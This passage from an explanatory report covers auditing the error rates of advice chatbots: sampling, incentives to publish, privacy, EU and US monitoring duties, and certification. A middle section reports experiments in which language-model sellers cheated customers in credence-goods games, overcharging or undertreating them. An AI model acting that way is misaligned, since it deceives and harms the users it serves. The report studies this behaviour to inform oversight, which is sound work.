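The auditor needs a threshold for changes in the error rate that ordinary sampling variation will rarely cross. In the design above, two months' estimates have to differ by about 1.2 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. If nothing has changed, a comparison will still cross that threshold about 5% of the time, so crossing it should lead to extra reading rather than an immediate shutdown. Even one critical error, however, is reason to investigate.

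An outside auditor may not know when a company has changed its model. Running a few dozen seeded cases every day would help, because a sudden change in the answers suggests an unannounced update. The change could also be chance, so the auditor should know how much the answers normally vary from day to day.

A company that releases a new model every month also can't combine a year of cores as if they described one system, so its upper bound on the critical error rate stays near 0.25% even if reviewers find no critical errors all year. It could borrow Utah's staged approach by giving each new model to a small random share of users and having experts read their high-stakes conversations before everyone else gets it. With 1% of the traffic in the example above, the experts would read about 1,000 high-stakes answers a month. If they found no critical errors, the auditor could rule out a rate above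 0.3% on those topics before the general release.

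## Who can run such an audit, and who has reason to?

The audit just described costs about $70,000 a month and requires the service's logs. A large AI company has both the money and the logs. It has good reason to look for errors, since it can't fix mistakes it hasn't found, but much less reason to publish the results. If it announces that 5% of its answers are wrong, critics can use that figure against it, but they have no comparable figure for rivals that publish nothing.

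Users could in principle hold that silence against the rivals, assuming that a company with a good figure would publish it. But this works only if users expect a figure and every company measures it the same way. In the scribe audit, a stricter instruction alone more than tripled the share of notes counted as having an error, so the company with the strictest standard could look like the worst.

Outsiders are often keener to publish, but they lack the conversations.

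| Who | What they can do | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sample the logs, test updates before release | They gain little by publishing errors |
| Organisations that deploy a chatbot, such as hospitals | Review their own users' conversations, follow up some outcomes, change supplier | Errors embarrass them too, and they may not know when the model changes |
| Regulators | Demand records, pose as customers, impose penalties | Many chatbots fall outside their powers |
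| Consumer groups | Run test cases and publish unwelcome results | They can't see what real users ask |
| Academics | Run test cases, collect donated conversations, develop methods | Companies often replace a model before the study appears |

Organisations that deploy AI advice probably have the best mix of access and motive. A hospital that offers patients a chatbot has records of their conversations, is responsible for their care and can switch suppliers. The GOV.UK Chat team has published accuracy figures, including the unflattering early ones.

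### What would make a seller honest?

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model of credence goods, a seller diagnoses the customer's problem, provides a cheap or an expensive treatment, and charges for one or the other. Liability means the seller must provide a treatment that solves the problem. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment they got, though not whether they needed it.

Each rule prevents a different kind of cheating. If a garage is paid only when the car runs, it can still do a minor repair and bill for a major one. Showing the customer the replaced parts keeps the garage from charging for work it didn't do, but it may still replace parts that were fine if the bigger job is more profitable.

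Later experiments assigned numbers to this situation. Half the customers have a big problem and half a small one, and solving either is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves either kind. A customer who stays away gets 1.6.

With neither rule, a selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. A customer who foresees this expects to gain 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus the price, so won't pay more than 3 (prices are whole numbers). Under liability, competition should push the price to 5, which leaves the customer with 5 and the seller with an average profit of 1. Verifiability should work equally well if sellers charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, because they make a profit of 1 on either and have no reason to cheat. Either rule doubles the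 combined gain per customer, from 3 to 6.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested the theory with 936 participants, whose behavior didn't quite match it. They found that liability made a crucial difference and verifiability at best a minor one. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided less than buyers needed.

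A chatbot's user can already read the whole answer, so liability is the main thing missing. The equivalent of the cheap treatment might be a small model's quick answer to a question that needed a careful search of the current rules, and the user would see a fluent answer whether or not that search was done.

### Language models as sellers

Erlei had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the seller. When told to maximise its own earnings, or given no objective, it usually cheated where the rules allowed. Human customers seemed to expect this. With neither rule in force, 44% to 50% of them approached an AI seller, compared with 66% for a human one. The difference disappeared under liability.

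In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model and choose its objective. The most popular objectives were maximising the seller's earnings and maximising the combined earnings of seller and customer. With neither rule in force, the market achieved 52% of its potential income when customers couldn't see the chosen objective and 74% when they could. Disclosure cut the share of customers who chose a selfish model from 53% to 11%, and raised the share who chose one that maximised combined earnings from 20% to 58%.

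However, sellers still earned the most, 1.9 each on average, when the only model on offer was selfish and customers didn't know it. They earned 1.5 when they could choose the model's objective and customers could see it.

The disclosures in this experiment were always true. Erlei warns that without regulation, customers would probably dismiss such statements because a selfish seller would make them too. Even a true statement can mislead. In a simulation with liability, models told to maximise combined earnings overcharged 92% of the time, since overcharging moves money from customer to seller without changing the total. An auditor therefore has to check a model's behaviour as well as its maker's instructions.

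In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played both sellers and customers for 16 rounds. When neither rule was in force and customers couldn't recognise sellers from one round to the next, sellers with no stated objective undertreated almost every customer with a big problem. The rate fell to about 2% when sellers were told to care only about fairness, and to 6% when they were told to maximise combined earnings.

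The simulated customers kept returning to dishonest sellers as long as prices were low, so repeat business didn't discipline those sellers. Letting customers recognise sellers raised total income when the sellers had no stated objective but lowered it when they were selfish. The models that maximised combined earnings charged so little that they lost money in these markets, which no company could sustain.

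These results are better evidence about companies' incentives than about how often chatbots are wrong. The sellers always had a perfect diagnosis, so any undertreatment was a choice, whereas a chatbot that quotes last year's tax rate has usually made an unintended error. Each study also tested one model in a simplified game, and a differently worded instruction might have changed the model's behaviour.

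Liability can reduce honest mistakes too, since a company that pays for its errors has reason to find them. But a user has to notice an error before making a claim, and then prove it. Liability may also discourage audits, because a company's list of known errors could become evidence against it in court. A law could address this by limiting the use of audit records in court while requiring the company to warn any user whose conversation contained a critical error.

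### Getting access to conversations

People tell chatbots about debts, pregnancies and family disputes, and most never agreed to let a stranger read those conversations. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare illness and a small town together can identify someone. Where a clinic provides the chatbot, medical confidentiality may restrict access further.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. To judge an answer, a reviewer needs the conversation, its date, the model version and any facts the service had stored about the user, but doesn't need access to the model. The company's standing instructions and its figures on what people ask are more sensitive, but an auditor could see them under a confidentiality agreement.

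The simplest way to protect privacy is to sample only users who consent, as the developer's own audit of Ash did. But if 30% of users consent, and 4% of the answers they receive are wrong, compared with 8% for everyone else, the audit will report 4% when the true rate is 6.8%. The company could test for this by running an AI judge on both groups' conversations within its own systems and publishing how often it flagged answers in each group. This would reveal some differences without anyone reading the other users' conversations, though users may object to the automated reading as well.

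Researchers can collect donated conversations without the company's help. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected more than 15,000 health conversations this way. But donors choose whether to take part, and the most embarrassing conversations may be the least likely to be donated.

Outside reviewers can also work inside the company, reading conversations on its computers and taking away only their verdicts. This allows a random sample, as long as the reviewers draw it themselves and can publish the results without the company's approval. Otherwise the company can end the arrangement when it dislikes the findings.

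The most private option is for the company to publish only totals, as Anthropic did after Claude classified 1.5 million conversations. Outsiders then have to trust the classification. Letting outside reviewers check a random sample of the conversations would help. If they checked 300 and found none misclassified, they could rule out a misclassification rate above 1% with about 95% confidence.

### Legal duties to monitor

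The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to monitor them after release. According to *Article 72*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's lifetime.

The duty has not yet taken effect. The law firm Cooley says that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. Most of the technical standards are late. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

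The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, and systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. These systems make or inform decisions about people. Ordinary advice to the public about tax, pensions or benefits isn't on the list.

The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that suggests suitable public support services and fills in parts of the application. This system falls outside the benefits category because its purpose is not to evaluate eligibility. So if an authority uses AI to reject a disability claim, the provider of that system will have to monitor it, but the provider of a commercial chatbot that wrongly tells the same person not to apply will probably have no such duty.

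A general chatbot could still come under the rules. The law firm William Fry notes that if a system's broad intended purpose includes a high-risk use, the whole system counts as high-risk. Providers therefore have a reason to exclude such uses in their terms, even if users ask for them anyway.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 72 doesn't require providers to publish an error rate or have experts review a random sample. The Commission could recommend both in its template. Otherwise, a provider might rely only on complaints and incident reports, which miss the errors that users don't notice.

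Intended use also matters in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but a general chatbot sold without medical claims usually falls outside these rules, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires the firms it regulates to monitor the outcomes their retail customers get. That duty covers a bank's own chatbot but usually not a general chatbot answering the same question about an Individual Savings Account.

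Regulators can also permit a system on the condition that it is monitored, as Utah did for prescription renewals, though the company's own physicians did the first reviews. In a letter about the pilot, the American College of Physicians argued that agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that a system is safe to use alone. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence and for reports of near misses as well as harm. Near-miss reports are especially useful while humans still review every case, because they show what would have happened without the reviewer.

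### Certifying a chatbot

Most users will never read an audit, but they might look for a certificate. *AI Gives Medical Advice Every Day. Who's Checking Whether It's Safe?* (Ballon) describes ALICE, a project in which a University of Southern California team has developed ways to test whether health chatbots' answers are accurate, complete and suitably urgent. Jonathan May, one of the project's leaders, wants independent testing to lead to a kind of certification that consumers can trust.

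The testing isn't ready to support a certificate by itself. The project's best automated method for finding omissions caught more than 90% of them in one set of tests, but it also raised many false alarms, so experts would still have to check what it flags. The $6.2 million federal award that funded the work was due to end in September 2026, and the team was preparing to share its data and methods so that others could continue.

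A certificate applies only to the model tested, which the company may replace next month. Measuring the error rate of 12 releases a year would take 1,800 hours of expert reading, at the 150 hours per release calculated earlier. A large company could staff that work, but a small charity probably couldn't.

A certificate could cover a single version and expire when the company changes it, unless the new version passes the same seeded test cases and a smaller expert review. In a related arrangement, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise in advance a medical device maker's plan for specified changes. Alternatively, a certifier could approve the company's monitoring process, including its rules for withdrawing a bad update. That approval would remain valid when the model changed, but users could easily mistake it for a promise that the answers are right.

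Certification also creates a conflict of interest if companies choose and pay their certifier, since a strict certifier would lose customers. A regulator could reduce the conflict by collecting the fees and assigning the certifier. Someone still has to set a pass mark. Marjorie Freedman, who leads ALICE, asks about a chatbot, "If it's 90% right, what do you do?" Users of a certified chatbot still wouldn't know which answers were in the other 10%.

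### What a published audit should state

With or without a certificate, readers need to know how an auditor arrived at an error rate. This is how an invented audit might report the essentials:

| Item | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Sampling frame | We drew 1,200 answers at random from 1.1 million on health, tax and benefits, excluding the 4% of users who had opted out |
| Dates and versions | All the answers date from 1 to 31 October, and the company changed the model on 14 October |
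| Reviewing standard | Reviewers counted omissions and judged each answer on the whole conversation; the full instructions are attached |
| Agreement | Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 94% of answers (kappa 0.37), and a third settled the rest |
| Severity scale | "Critical" means that acting on the answer could cause serious harm or loss; examples are attached |
| Result | 60 answers (5.0%, interval 3.8% to 6.2%) contained an error, and three (0.25%, interval 0.05% to 0.7%) a critical one |
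| Who paid | The company paid, and could correct facts but not block publication |

The invented auditor should also report the results from before and after 14 October separately, because the 5.0% describes a mixture of two models.

Who funds an audit doesn't determine whether its result is right, and the test of AI judges on omissions was unflattering to Fox's employer. But a company that pays for ten audits and publishes only the most favorable one can mislead readers without changing any verdicts. Auditors could prevent this by publicly registering each audit before drawing the sample, so that readers can see which ones were never published.
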